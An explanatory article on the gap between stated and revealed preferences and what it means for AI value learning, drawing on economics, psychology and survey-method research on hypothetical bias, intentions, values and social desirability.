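# Stated Preferences and Actual Behaviour as a Basis for AI Value Learning

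## What are stated and revealed preferences, and how does an AI system learn from them?

Stated preferences are the preferences people express in surveys, interviews or instructions. Revealed preferences are the ones an observer infers from people's choices when those choices have consequences. Economists have used both measures for decades. They matter to AI research because of *value learning*, in which an AI system tries to infer what people want instead of having a programmer specify it. Nearly all the evidence available to such a system is either what people say or what they do.

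Stated and revealed preferences can disagree. Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that saving money matters most and asks it to arrange a week of travel. The assistant offers a cheap and an expensive option for each booking, and the user approves the expensive one every time, choosing the direct flight, the hotel by the station and the flexible ticket. The user may be wrong to think of themselves as thrifty. They may put money first over the year as a whole, with this week an exception. Or they may have meant by "saving money" that they don't want to overpay for what they get. The assistant's log is consistent with all three explanations, so the assistant has to book next week's trip without knowing which is right.

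### Terms

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes this ranking, which belongs to somebody, from the claim that one thing simply is better than another. A *value* is a broad standard, such as honesty, security or thrift, by which a person judges many options. The traveller reported a value and then expressed a series of preferences through bookings. Someone can sincerely value thrift and still pay extra when comfort or time outweighs it, though "matters most" becomes less plausible after enough such bookings. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) objects that AI developers tend to treat preferences as values made concrete, and so assume that a system fitted to people's preferences also fits their values. The term "stated preference" is used loosely for reports of both values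 and preferences.

A *considered preference* is what a person would endorse after reflection and with relevant information. The philosopher Richard Arneson's version requires thorough deliberation, all the pertinent facts, a calm mood and no errors of reasoning. Nobody can observe these preferences directly, and there seems to be no easy way to work them out. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) add in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people can have different preferences about the conditions themselves. Some may feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives, which would make a calm mood the wrong condition for them.

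The research often uses the *effect size d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely individuals spread around their average). Suppose people who fill in a questionnaire alone rate the importance of saving money at 65 out of 100 on average, people who answer an interviewer rate it at 70, and the standard deviation in both groups is 25. Then d = (70 − 65) / 25 = 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve, two groups at d = 0.2 overlap by about 92%.

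### Where the two measures come from

Economists developed the idea of revealed preference to avoid relying on mental states they couldn't observe. The consumer theory of the 1870s relied on utility in the sense of felt pleasure and pain. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* recounts how economists of the 1930s reduced utility to a ranking of better and worse, and how Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to drop the mental ranking too and start from choices. If a shopper takes A when B is also available, the choice reveals a preference for A over B, and a consistent shopper will then take B only when A is not available. Without the assumption of consistency, a single choice gives no basis for predicting others.

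Samuelson wanted to get rid of "the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Most economists adopted his method but not his philosophy, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a psychological interpretation of preference now seems to dominate in economics too. The Encyclopedia also gives an example of how much a choice depends on its setting. A polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in a basket, but would take it if there were also an orange. She presumably likes apples equally in both cases.

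Stated preference methods became established where economists had no purchases to observe. No one buys the survival of a wetland, so an economist who wants to put a monetary value on it has to ask people what they would pay. S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed such surveys in 1947, and Robert K. Davis ran the first practical one in 1963, asking hunters and tourists how much they valued a wilderness area in Maine. The results were close to an estimate based on what visitors spent to travel there. Other economists trusted these surveys less because respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. They call the difference between answers given when nothing is at stake and choices made when something is *hypothetical bias*, and they have been measuring it ever since.

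### What an AI system has to go on

*Elicitation* is any procedure that draws out a person's preferences, by question or by choice. People can state their preferences to an AI system through typed instructions, a settings page where they describe the answers they like, an interview or a questionnaire. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people scored items beginning "It is important that an AI language model..." from 0 to 100 before holding the conversations recorded in the dataset. The written principles that some developers train a model to follow are also stated preferences, but they come from a few people and apply to everyone who uses the model.

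A sincere statement of preferences can still be misleading. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent finds one with an extremely long layover and buys a nonrefundable ticket. The traveller did want a cheap flight, but had other preferences they didn't think to mention.

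AI systems can learn revealed preferences from usage logs and demonstrations. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants that adapt to their users, similarly distinguishes preferences that users specify from preferences that the system infers. A music service uses logs when it records what a listener plays and recommends more of it. In a demonstration, a person performs a task while the system observes, and the system usually learns from this through *inverse reinforcement learning*. It looks for a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, under which the person's behaviour would be the best available. Then it tries to obtain more of that reward on the person's behalf. Many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including a useless one that scores every outcome the same.

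Since people are not perfectly rational, many versions of the method allow for mistakes. A standard assumption is that someone facing options A and B, with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, picks A with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

where β says how reliably the person picks what is better for them. At β = 0 they toss a coin. At β = 1, with A ahead by one unit of reward, they pick A about 73% of the time. The program sees the choices and works backwards to the rewards.

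In Ellis and Huang's experiment, each participant revealed their preferences by making 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then stated them by writing a prompt describing how they like to choose. One AI agent received the choices and another received the prompt, and each predicted what the same person would pick in 13 new pairs.

Ratings are harder to classify as stated or revealed preferences, yet much of chatbot training depends on them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their marks (typically with the formula above), and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers have classified ratings both ways. Chen and colleagues treat the scores that PRISM participants gave to 29,347 chatbot responses as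 revealed preferences, which they compare with the questionnaire answers. Franklin and colleagues count a user's rating of a song or film as a stated preference, which they contrast with what the user goes on to play.

Annotators' ratings of chatbot answers fall between stated and revealed preferences. They resemble choices because an annotator reacts to a particular answer, much as a shopper reacts to a particular coat, and doesn't have to describe themselves. They resemble survey answers because the annotator is responding to a question, and someone else will use the chatbot. In an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), changing the wording of the question shifted participants' preferences towards whichever mathematical model of preference the experimenters had picked as a target.

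Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things an AI could align with: a person's instructions; their expressed intentions, or what they meant by the instructions; their revealed preferences; their informed preferences, or what they would want if they were rational and informed; their interests, or what is objectively good for them; and values, meaning what the AI morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society. Informed preferences are close to considered ones. The choice of target partly determines the choice of technique. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) matches inverse reinforcement learning to revealed preferences, and methods that try to correct for a person's cognitive biases to informed preferences. Choosing between these targets when they conflict is as much a moral question as a technical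 one.

### A model of the gap

Two equations help distinguish the possibilities. Let $v$ be what the person values, such as the weight they give to cost relative to comfort on a scale from 0 to 10. Let $s$ be the weight they state and $a$ the weight their actions imply.

$$s = v + b_s + e_s$$

$$a = v + b_a + e_a$$

Each $b$ is a systematic distortion, which shifts the result in the same direction every time. Each $e$ is noise, which varies in direction from day to day and averages out to zero. Asking the same question on twenty different days and averaging the answers removes most of $e_s$ but leaves $b_s$ unchanged.

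Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$s - a = (b_s - b_a) + (e_s - e_a)$$

and $v$ has dropped out. If the traveller's words put the weight on cost at 9 and their bookings put it at 2, the gap is 7 whether $v$ is 9 (honest words, seven points of distortion in the bookings) or 2 (the reverse) or anything in between. The size of a gap, however carefully someone measures it, cannot say which side is off.

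To find that out, researchers need to change one suspected distortion while holding $v$ fixed, and see whether $s$ changes. The three main suspected distortions of stated preferences are social desirability bias, incidental mood and construal level. *Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that make one look good to others or to oneself. It should push answers in a predictable direction, so it belongs in $b_s$. *Incidental mood* is a feeling present at the time of the question but caused by something unrelated. It looks more like $e_s$, because it may tilt every answer in one sitting but varies from day to day. *Construal level* is how abstractly or concretely a person thinks of something. If questionnaires always ask in general terms ("how important is saving money?") while bookings always involve particular choices, any effect of construal level will be systematic and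 belong in $b_s$, unless one prefers to say that the two procedures measure different things.

Noise and distortion also affect data from many people differently. Suppose that $v$ varies from person to person, nobody distorts anything, and each measure carries independent noise with the same variance as $v$. Statements and actions will then have a correlation of 0.5. If instead there is no noise and everyone overstates their thrift by exactly two points, the average statement shifts away from the average action, but the correlation stays at 1. A study that reports a weak correlation has therefore found something different from a study that reports a shifted average.

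The formula for noisy choice accounts for random error, $e_a$, through β, but it omits steady bias, $b_a$. If the traveller books the more expensive option every time because the assistant always lists it first, the program will infer that they like expensive travel. Making β smaller doesn't help, because it only treats a steady habit as random error. The problem extends beyond this formula. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that no one can recover both a person's preferences and their degree of rationality from behaviour without normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

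### Preferences made on the spot

All of this assumes that there is a stable $v$ to distort. The psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no stable $v$ and construct a preference when asked for one.

His main evidence comes from a pair of bets that he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The riskier bet gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Players first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. The most likely explanation is that naming a price in money draws attention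 to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the odds. The pattern also appears outside casinos. When participants in another experiment compared cleaner air with a better computer, 41% chose the air but put the higher price on the computer.

In both results, two reasonable procedures produced opposite rankings, which is not a gap between talk and action in the ordinary sense. If the ranking depends on the procedure, there is no fixed point from which to measure the distance $b_s$. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but confirmed it. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which suggests that experience can give people a stable preference they lacked before. Slovic himself makes the claim for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar,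 such as careers or surgical treatments.

The two equations are therefore usable in some places and doubtful in others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that preferences also change over time, so even where $v$ exists, it describes a person's preferences only at a particular time. Someone who has taken fifty trips they booked probably has a settled view about layovers. It is much less clear that an annotator has one about how harmful a borderline chatbot answer is. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) place such ratings on a scale from no preference, through preferences made up on the spot, to genuine ones. They accept that a person who picks A over B in three settings out of four has a weak preference, and that a developer can defend training on it. But if a person had no view and ticked a box, their answer contains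 no preference for the reward model to learn. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

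## How far do people's choices depart from what they say?

In surveys, people usually say they would pay 1.2 to 2 times what they actually pay. About half of the people who intend to do something don't do it. In one experiment, most people said they would never hurt a stranger for money, but nearly everyone who got the chance did so. These figures are hard to compare because answers can be wrong in different ways.

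Suppose an AI assistant asks Ana and Ben what they would pay for a night at a hotel by the station and at a hotel with a pool. Ana says $120 for the station hotel and $100 for the one with the pool, and Ben says $90 and $80. If both actually pay half of what they said, their answers give the wrong average but still show correctly that Ana pays more than Ben and that both prefer the station hotel. If Ana instead pays $45 and $40 while Ben pays $60 and $55, the answers also put the two people in the wrong order. If Ana pays $50 for the station hotel and $60 for the one with the pool, her answers put the hotels in the wrong order. An assistant that only has to pick a hotel for Ana can still choose correctly when the average is wrong, but not when the order of the hotels is wrong.

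Research on money mostly measures the average gap between what people say and what they do. Research on intentions and values mostly uses correlations to measure whether people rank in the same order on both. Less research has examined whether people's statements and choices rank the options in the same order, although an AI system often needs that ranking.

### Money

The usual experiment compares two groups. One group says what they would pay for something, such as a mug, without having to pay. The other group makes the same decision knowing that they may have to pay, for instance in an auction where the winner must buy. The size of the hypothetical bias is the first group's average divided by the second's, so a ratio of 1.35 means that people overstated what they would pay by 35% on average.

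Researchers have pooled these experiments many times, and their results look contradictory. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) found that people in 29 studies overstated their valuations by a factor of about 3, or 200%. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) reported a ratio of only 1.35, or 35%. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the range of estimates as 35% to 200%.

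Most of that range comes from comparing a median (35%) with a mean (200%). The mean ratio in Murphy and colleagues' data is 2.60, a 160% overstatement, which is not far below List and Gallet's figure. It is that high because a few of the 83 comparisons have very large ratios, up to 25. For example, five studies with ratios of 1, 1.1, 1.35, 2 and 8 have a median of 1.35, a mean of 2.69 and a geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) of 1.88. The overstatement is therefore 35%, 169% or 88%, depending on which average is used.

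Later collections are skewed in the same way. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, found a mean of 2.11 and a median of 1.41 across 462 comparisons from 87 studies. Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues (2019), in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, found an unweighted average of 3.2, which fell to 1.79 when they pooled the studies with enough detail and gave more weight to the precise ones.

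*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) gives the lowest estimate of the large reviews, an average overstatement of 21% across 77 studies of ordinary goods and services. This figure comes from the geometric mean of the ratios of stated to actual willingness to pay, after excluding two extreme results. In one of those, people said they would pay $109 and paid $12. In 16 of the remaining 115 comparisons, people understated what they would pay. So for an ordinary purchase, an overstatement of 20% to 40% is a better guess than 200%, though an occasional study finds a far larger one.

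Some of the disagreement has other causes. List and Gallet included questions about what people would accept to give something up, as well as what they would pay to get it. Murphy and colleagues point out that two of the eight observations about giving something up had ratios at least 17 times the average of the rest, and that both came from a single study that used one procedure for the stated amounts and another for the real ones. Kanya and colleagues found that such mismatches are common. When the procedures differ, nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the absence of real money. The ratio also depends on whether researchers tried to reduce the bias. In Atozou and colleagues' data, it averages 1.42 where they used some technique to do so and 2.52 where they didn't.

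The gap also seems to grow with the amount people say they would pay. In Murphy and colleagues' model, people who say they would pay $10 pay about $10, those who say $21.50 pay two thirds of it, and those who say $32.50 pay half. It is unclear whether the gap is larger for public goods, such as wetlands, than for private goods, the things people buy. Atozou and colleagues list three earlier meta-analyses that found a smaller gap for private goods, one that found a larger gap and one that found no significant difference. In their own data, the medians for the two kinds of goods are nearly the same.

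Overstatement isn't universal either. When transport researchers ask people what they would pay to shorten a journey, the stated value of an hour saved is usually well below the value implied by real trips. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues therefore define hypothetical bias without assuming a direction in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*.

All of these ratios take real payments as the benchmark, and people made most of those payments in experiments. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) pooled more than 130 studies and found that stated spending was almost twice real spending. But Hu warned that the "real" shop was often a classroom with shelves, where some of the shoppers knew they were being watched (Crane, 2018, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*). Haghani and colleagues looked at experiments in which people choose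 among described options, and found only seven comparisons with everyday choices and thirty-nine with choices in a laboratory task that had something at stake.

### Do the rankings survive?

It matters whether the bias is uniform. If everyone overstated everything by the same factor, a value learner could easily correct the bias by dividing every stated amount by 1.3.

The evidence on how well surveys rank options is moderately encouraging. In 1996 Richard Carson and colleagues collected 616 pairs of estimates of the value of goods such as fishing trips and cleaner air, one from a survey and one from behaviour, such as what visitors spent on travel. Murphy and colleagues cite this work for a correlation of 0.89, but in Carson's own summary 0.89 is the average ratio of the stated to the behavioural value, and the rank correlation is between 0.78 and 0.92, depending on how he treats extreme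 cases. Either way, the surveys put the goods in roughly the right order. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the goods differed greatly in value, and it is harder to order similar options, such as two similar hotels.

Schmidt and Bijmolt's results show how the order could go wrong. Their model predicts a 9% overstatement for everyday products and 28% for specialty goods, which take more effort to choose. Suppose someone says they would pay $10.50 for a specialty item and $10 for an everyday one. Dividing by 1.28 and 1.09 gives about $8.20 and $9.17, so the everyday item comes out ahead. (These are averages over many studies, and one shopper may be nothing like them.)

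To check whether a survey correctly ranks people by their willingness to pay, researchers have to survey people and offer the same people a real purchase, which they rarely do. Mandy Ryan and colleagues did both in *External Validity of Contingent Valuation* (2017). Everyone who had said no to a price in the survey also declined the real purchase, but some who had said yes didn't buy.

### When the averages agree

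Several recent experiments found no significant difference between people's responses to real and hypothetical stakes. These experiments mostly involve choosing between safe and risky bets, choosing between money now and money later, or taking tests of reasoning. Some economists have concluded that they can stop paying participants in such studies. Fitzgerald (2026) argues that this doesn't follow, because most researchers want to know how changing an option changes people's choices, not what the average choice is.

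He gives the example of a food product with or without a sustainability label. Suppose that four groups of shoppers state or pay the following amounts, on average:

| | Without label | With label | Average | Effect of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real money | $4.00 | $4.20 | $4.10 | $0.20 |
| Hypothetical | $3.60 | $4.60 | $4.10 | $1.00 |

The averages are identical, so a standard test would find no hypothetical bias. Yet the label is worth five times as much in the hypothetical answers as in the real ones. In Fitzgerald's notation, $\beta_2$ is the effect of hypothetical stakes on the unlabelled product, here −$0.40. $\beta_3$ is the difference that hypothetical stakes make to the effect of the label, here $1.00 − $0.20 = $0.80. When half the shoppers see the label, the gap between the averages is

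$$\beta_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_3 = -0.40 + 0.40 = 0$$

A zero gap therefore provides no information about $\beta_3$. Estimating $\beta_3$ requires varying both the label and the stakes, which few experimenters do.

A value-learning system will estimate how much someone cares about sustainability from how their answers change when the label appears. If it learned from the hypothetical row, it would set the weight on sustainability five times too high, and a check on average spending would not reveal the mistake.

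The algebra is hard to dispute, but there is less evidence that such cases are common. Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments that had varied both whether the stakes were real and a second condition. In the first, people divided five euros between themselves and a stranger, and those playing with imaginary money gave over nine percentage points more. The second condition was whether players "gave" from their own envelope or "took" from the stranger's. Hypothetical stakes appeared to change the effect of that wording by an even larger amount in the opposite direction, but the estimate is very imprecise. In the second experiment, hypothetical stakes made people 18 points more likely to choose a yogurt, with no detectable change in the effect of shopping in virtual reality. In the third, people answered numerical questions after seeing an arbitrary number. Their answers were about six points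 higher without real stakes, while the effect of the arbitrary number hardly changed. Average responses differed between real and hypothetical stakes in all three experiments, so none is an example of equal averages with unequal effects.

### Intentions

For about fifty years, psychologists have studied a related problem by asking people whether they intend to do something, such as exercise five times a week, and later checking whether they did. In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour, which accounts for 28% of the variation in behaviour. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.42 from 465 studies. Intentions partly reflect what people already do, and the correlation falls to 0.22 once past behaviour is taken into account.

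As in Ryan's survey, a "no" predicted behaviour better than a "yes". In the studies that Sheeran could break down by intention, a median of 47% of the people who intended to act did not, while only 7% of those who didn't intend to act did so anyway.

*The Intention-Behavior Gap*, by the psychologists Sheeran and Thomas Webb, points out that a correlation doesn't show what would happen if someone's intention changed. Their earlier paper, *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), gathered 47 experiments that tested this. Each experiment gave a randomly chosen group a treatment that strengthened its intentions, then compared its behaviour with a control group's. On average, intentions rose by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36.

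This is roughly the effect one would expect from the correlation, although psychologists usually describe it as disappointing. If behaviour moves by 0.53 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intention, a rise of 0.66 in intention should produce a rise of 0.35 in behaviour. The treatments may also have worked partly in other ways, such as teaching people how to perform the behaviour, in which case intention accounts for less of the change. Results for exercise are weaker. Ryan Rhodes and Lise Dickau found in 2012 that raising intentions to exercise by d = 0.45 raised exercise by only 0.15.

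The intention gap has causes other than a difference between stated and revealed preferences. Someone who meant to go running and didn't may have preferred to stay on the sofa, but they may also have forgotten, worked late or hurt a knee. A hypothetical price and a real price are answers to the same question on the same day, whereas an intention has to last until the time comes to act on it.

### Values and the principle of compatibility

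Most researchers measure values with questionnaires developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in which people rate how important broad values such as security, tradition, achievement and benevolence are in their lives. In 2003 Anat Bardi and Schwartz compared people's ratings of ten values with how often they did things that express each one, as reported by the people themselves, their partners and their peers. People who rated stimulation or tradition highly were much more likely to act accordingly. The link between ratings and behaviour was moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

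Bardi and Schwartz suspect that social norms weaken some of the correlations between values and behaviour. Nearly everyone helps a friend who asks, however much they value benevolence, and behaviour that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. Such a weak correlation doesn't mean that people misreported their values. Correlations can also be too high, because people who like to think of themselves as adventurous may exaggerate both how much they value adventure and how adventurously they behave. Choices with money at stake avoid that problem. In an earlier experiment of Schwartz's, 90 students chose how to split money with another person. Cooperation correlated positively with benevolence and negatively with power, with both correlations a little under 0.4 in size. In 2022 Julie Lee, Bardi and colleagues found that a value correlates more strongly with behaviour among people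 who rate it as very important than among people who rate it as unimportant.

People's choices depart from their stated values partly because a value is broader than any single act. In 1977, Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein described what psychologists now call the *principle of compatibility*. Any behaviour involves an action, a target, a context and a time, and an attitude predicts behaviour well only if both are measured at the same level of detail on these four elements.

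In 1979, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard provided the best-known demonstration that attitudes predict behaviour better when the question is more specific. They asked one group of women about contraception in both general and specific terms, and found out two years later whether they had used the pill. The correlation with pill use was 0.08 for the women's attitude to birth control in general, 0.32 for their attitude to birth control pills, 0.53 for their attitude to using the pill, and 0.57 for their attitude to using it during the next two years.

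The other way to match the two is to keep the broad question and add up many acts. Fishbein and Ajzen had tried this in 1974 with attitudes to religion and a list of 100 religious behaviours, such as praying before meals. The attitude scales had an average correlation of about 0.14 with single behaviours, and between 0.6 and 0.7 with the total. Much of this improvement is arithmetic. If an attitude has correlation $r$ with each act, and the acts have an average correlation $\rho$ with one another, then its correlation with the sum of $n$ acts is

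$$R = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

If an attitude has a correlation of $r = 0.2$ with each single act, and the acts have a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ with each other, then the attitude's correlation is 0.46 with the sum of ten acts and 0.61 with the sum of a hundred. The correlation rises because the chance influences on each act tend to cancel out when the acts are added together.

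The acts have to be reasonably independent for this to work. The traveller who put saving money first made several expensive bookings, but they were all for one trip. If that trip was a honeymoon, the bookings are closer to one act than to seven, and are weak evidence against a general commitment to thrift. A year of bookings would be much better evidence. Chen and colleagues compared questionnaire answers with scores for particular responses, which also sets a broad statement against narrow reactions. Some disagreement would be likely even if everybody were candid and consistent.

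The principle can't explain the gap between stated and real amounts of money, because both amounts are for the same mug. Adding up many acts doesn't correct a shifted average either.

### Moral choices

One might expect the gap to be largest on moral questions, and Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues found a very large one in 2012. In their experiment, participants could earn up to £20 over a series of rounds. The more money they kept in a round, the more painful the electric shock they watched another person receive on video. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. When people only had to imagine the situation, 64% said they would never deliver a shock for money, but when the money was real, 96% delivered some.

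That contrast overstates how callous people were, because on average they gave up a good part of the money to weaken the shocks. The imagined version was also less detailed than the real one, and answers moved towards real behaviour as the researchers added detail, so the 64% partly reflects how little information people had.

Other researchers have found that people can behave better than they predict. In a 2011 experiment by Rimma Teper and colleagues, students took a maths test on a computer that would show them the answers if they pressed a key. Another group only imagined taking the test and predicted how much they would cheat. The students who took the test cheated less than that group predicted. People's forecasts of their own moral behaviour are evidently unreliable, but assuming that everyone behaves worse than they say would not correct them.

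Dries Bostyn and colleagues tested a version of the trolley problem in 2018. In the standard problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to kill one. Participants in the laboratory instead faced two cages of mice and a timer. If they did nothing, five mice would get a painful shock, and if they pressed a button, a single mouse would get it instead. No animal actually received a shock. Of the 192 people who faced the mice, 16% let the timer run out. Of 83 people who only read about the situation, 34% said they would. A majority chose the button in both groups, so the hypothetical answers matched the more popular choice but overstated the share of people who would do nothing.

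Participants who faced the mice had answered a set of traditional trolley problems beforehand. Their answers did not predict who would press the button, but were related to how people felt about the decision. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene replied in 2019 that this misunderstands the purpose of trolley problems. Psychologists use them to study how people think about a moral conflict, and they can be useful for that even if they don't predict how anyone will act. This is a fair defence of the method, but it offers little to an AI developer who wants to use people's answers as a guide to conduct.

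Ajzen and Fishbein would have predicted the weak correlation from their principle of compatibility, because the traditional dilemmas were about killing people and the real one was about hurting mice, which differ in both action and target. Only about thirty of the 192 participants chose not to intervene, which also leaves little variation to predict. The difference between 16% and 34% is harder to dismiss, because the imagined and real choices concerned the same mice.

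## Do people describe their values so as to look good?

People do adjust their answers to look good, but usually only modestly. False claims of having voted add about six percentage points to reported turnout in a leading American survey, and in three decades of experiments with sensitive questions, the distortion was typically under ten points. This is a problem for value learning because an AI assistant usually works for one person, and researchers can estimate the distortion far better for a group than for an individual.

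Social desirability bias, part of the steady error $b_s$ in what people state, can make people overstate or understate a value, depending on whom they have in mind. Someone may exaggerate their thrift to a parent but hide it on a first date. In most surveys the audience is a stranger, so people probably overstate what respectable strangers admire, such as voting and giving to charity.

### Impressing others and flattering oneself

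The psychologist Delroy Paulhus argued in 1984 that the bias has two parts. In *impression management*, the respondent knows the true answer and deliberately gives a more flattering one, while in *self-deceptive enhancement* the respondent believes the flattering answer. Paulhus's questionnaire uses different statements to measure each. Someone who claims never to have dropped litter is probably managing an impression, but someone who claims that their first impressions of people are usually right may well believe it. When Paulhus had students answer either anonymously or in public, the public setting raised their impression management scores more than their self-deception scores.

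Anonymity therefore removes the incentive to impress other people, but it doesn't correct respondents' flattering beliefs about themselves. A man who sincerely believes he puts his family before his work will say so on an unsigned form too, even if he is wrong.

*Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* reports experiments in which people divided money with a stranger and later recalled how much they had given. Those who had given less than they themselves considered fair tended to remember giving more than they had, even though they could earn money by remembering accurately. But what people called a fair split was still a good guide to what they gave, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.78 in three of the experiments. These are well above the correlations usually found between values and behaviour, probably because the question and the act concerned the same thing.

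### Checking answers against records

The most direct way to measure the bias is to ask people about things that can be checked against records. In 1950 Hugh Parry and Helen Crossley published a study that did this with several hundred Denver residents. About a third falsely claimed to have given to the city's charity drive, but almost nobody was wrong about having a telephone.

Researchers favour voting as a test of whether people misreport their behaviour to look good, because American election offices record who voted (though not for whom). The face-to-face part of the 2012 American National Election Study overestimated turnout by at least 13 percentage points. In a 2019 paper based on voter files, Simon Jackman and Bradley Spahn attributed six of those points, less than half of the error, to nonvoters who said they had voted. Another four arose because voters are more willing to take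 part in a political survey, and three because the survey itself apparently prompted some people to vote.

Stephen Ansolabehere and Eitan Hersh matched a large national survey to voter files from all fifty states and found in 2012 that people misreported only where one answer was more respectable than the other. Respondents reported their race and party registration accurately. Some of the false answers about voting could be honest mistakes, since people forget which elections they voted in, but forgetting should cause errors in both directions, and also on questions where neither answer looks better.

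Ansolabehere and Hersh also found that nonvoters who claimed to have voted were disproportionately politically engaged. This bias is harder to correct than a uniform exaggeration because it is largest among people who resemble real voters. It also makes engagement look like a better predictor of voting than it is. But someone who lies about having voted evidently thinks that voting matters, at least in other people's eyes, so for value learning their answer may be a fairly accurate report of what they value even though it is false about what they did.

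Researchers can't check a statement like "honesty matters to me" against official records, because no such records of people's values exist. They have to infer the bias in such answers from how the answers change when respondents have less reason to pretend.

### Questions that hide the individual answer

*Randomised response*, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, is one way to remove people's reason to lie. It uses chance to decide what each respondent has to do. Suppose 1,000 people each toss a coin that only they can see. Those who get heads must say yes, and those who get tails must truthfully answer the question "Have you ever stolen from a shop?" A yes doesn't show that someone has stolen, because the coin may have required it.

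Say that 650 people answer yes. About 500 of them did so because of the coin, which leaves 150 yeses among the 500 people who answered truthfully, or 30%. In general,

$$\text{true share} = 2 \times \text{observed share} - 1 = 2 \times 0.65 - 1 = 0.30$$

The added privacy makes the estimate less precise. If 1,000 people answered a direct question honestly, the result would be 30% with a margin of error of about 3 points, and using the coin doubles the margin to 6. The calculation also assumes that people follow the coin-toss rule. Many don't like saying yes to a question about theft when they have never stolen anything. If a tenth of the respondents say no whatever the coin shows, the number of yeses falls to 585 and the estimate to 17%.

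When researchers have checked randomised response against the truth, it has produced more honest answers than direct questions, but many answers were still false. Peter van der Heijden and colleagues (2000) interviewed Dutch people whom the authorities had already caught committing benefit fraud. About a quarter admitted it when asked directly, and a little under half admitted it with randomised response. A 2005 meta-analysis by Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found a smaller improvement. In studies where the researchers knew the truth about each respondent, an average of 38% of answers were false with randomised response, compared with 42% in ordinary face-to-face interviews.

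Surveys that hide individual answers can also overestimate how common something is. In 2017, Marc Höglinger and Andreas Diekmann tested a popular variant by asking about things that almost nobody has experienced, such as receiving a donated organ. It produced estimates of several percent, presumably because some people misread the instructions or answered at random. Researchers who judge such a method by how many people admit to something would have counted these inflated estimates as a success.

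A *list experiment* hides the answer in a total. In 1991 a survey asked white Americans how many things on a list made them angry, without asking which. One group saw three items: a higher petrol tax, million-dollar contracts for athletes, and companies that pollute. Another group saw the same three plus "a black family moving in next door". James Kuklinski and colleagues reported that white southerners named 1.95 items on average from the short list and 2.37 from the long one. Chance alone decided who got which list, so the difference estimates the share whom the extra item angered:

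$$2.37 - 1.95 = 0.42$$

or 42%. Outside the South the two averages were nearly the same.

Allyson Holbrook and Jon Krosnick (2010) used list experiments to estimate voter turnout. The estimates were lower than those from direct questions in a telephone survey but not in online surveys, which fits the idea that respondents mainly wanted to impress the interviewer. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro (2016) asked Mississippi voters how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on abortion. Direct questions badly underestimated the vote against the anti-abortion measure. List experiments came closer to the official count, and randomised response came closer still.

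In 2020 Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor pooled thirty years of list experiments and compared the results with answers to direct questions. The difference was typically below ten percentage points, and in some areas it was about zero. Many single list experiments can't detect a difference that small. For example, if the totals respondents report have a standard deviation of 0.9, an experiment with 500 people in each group has a margin of error of about 11 points.

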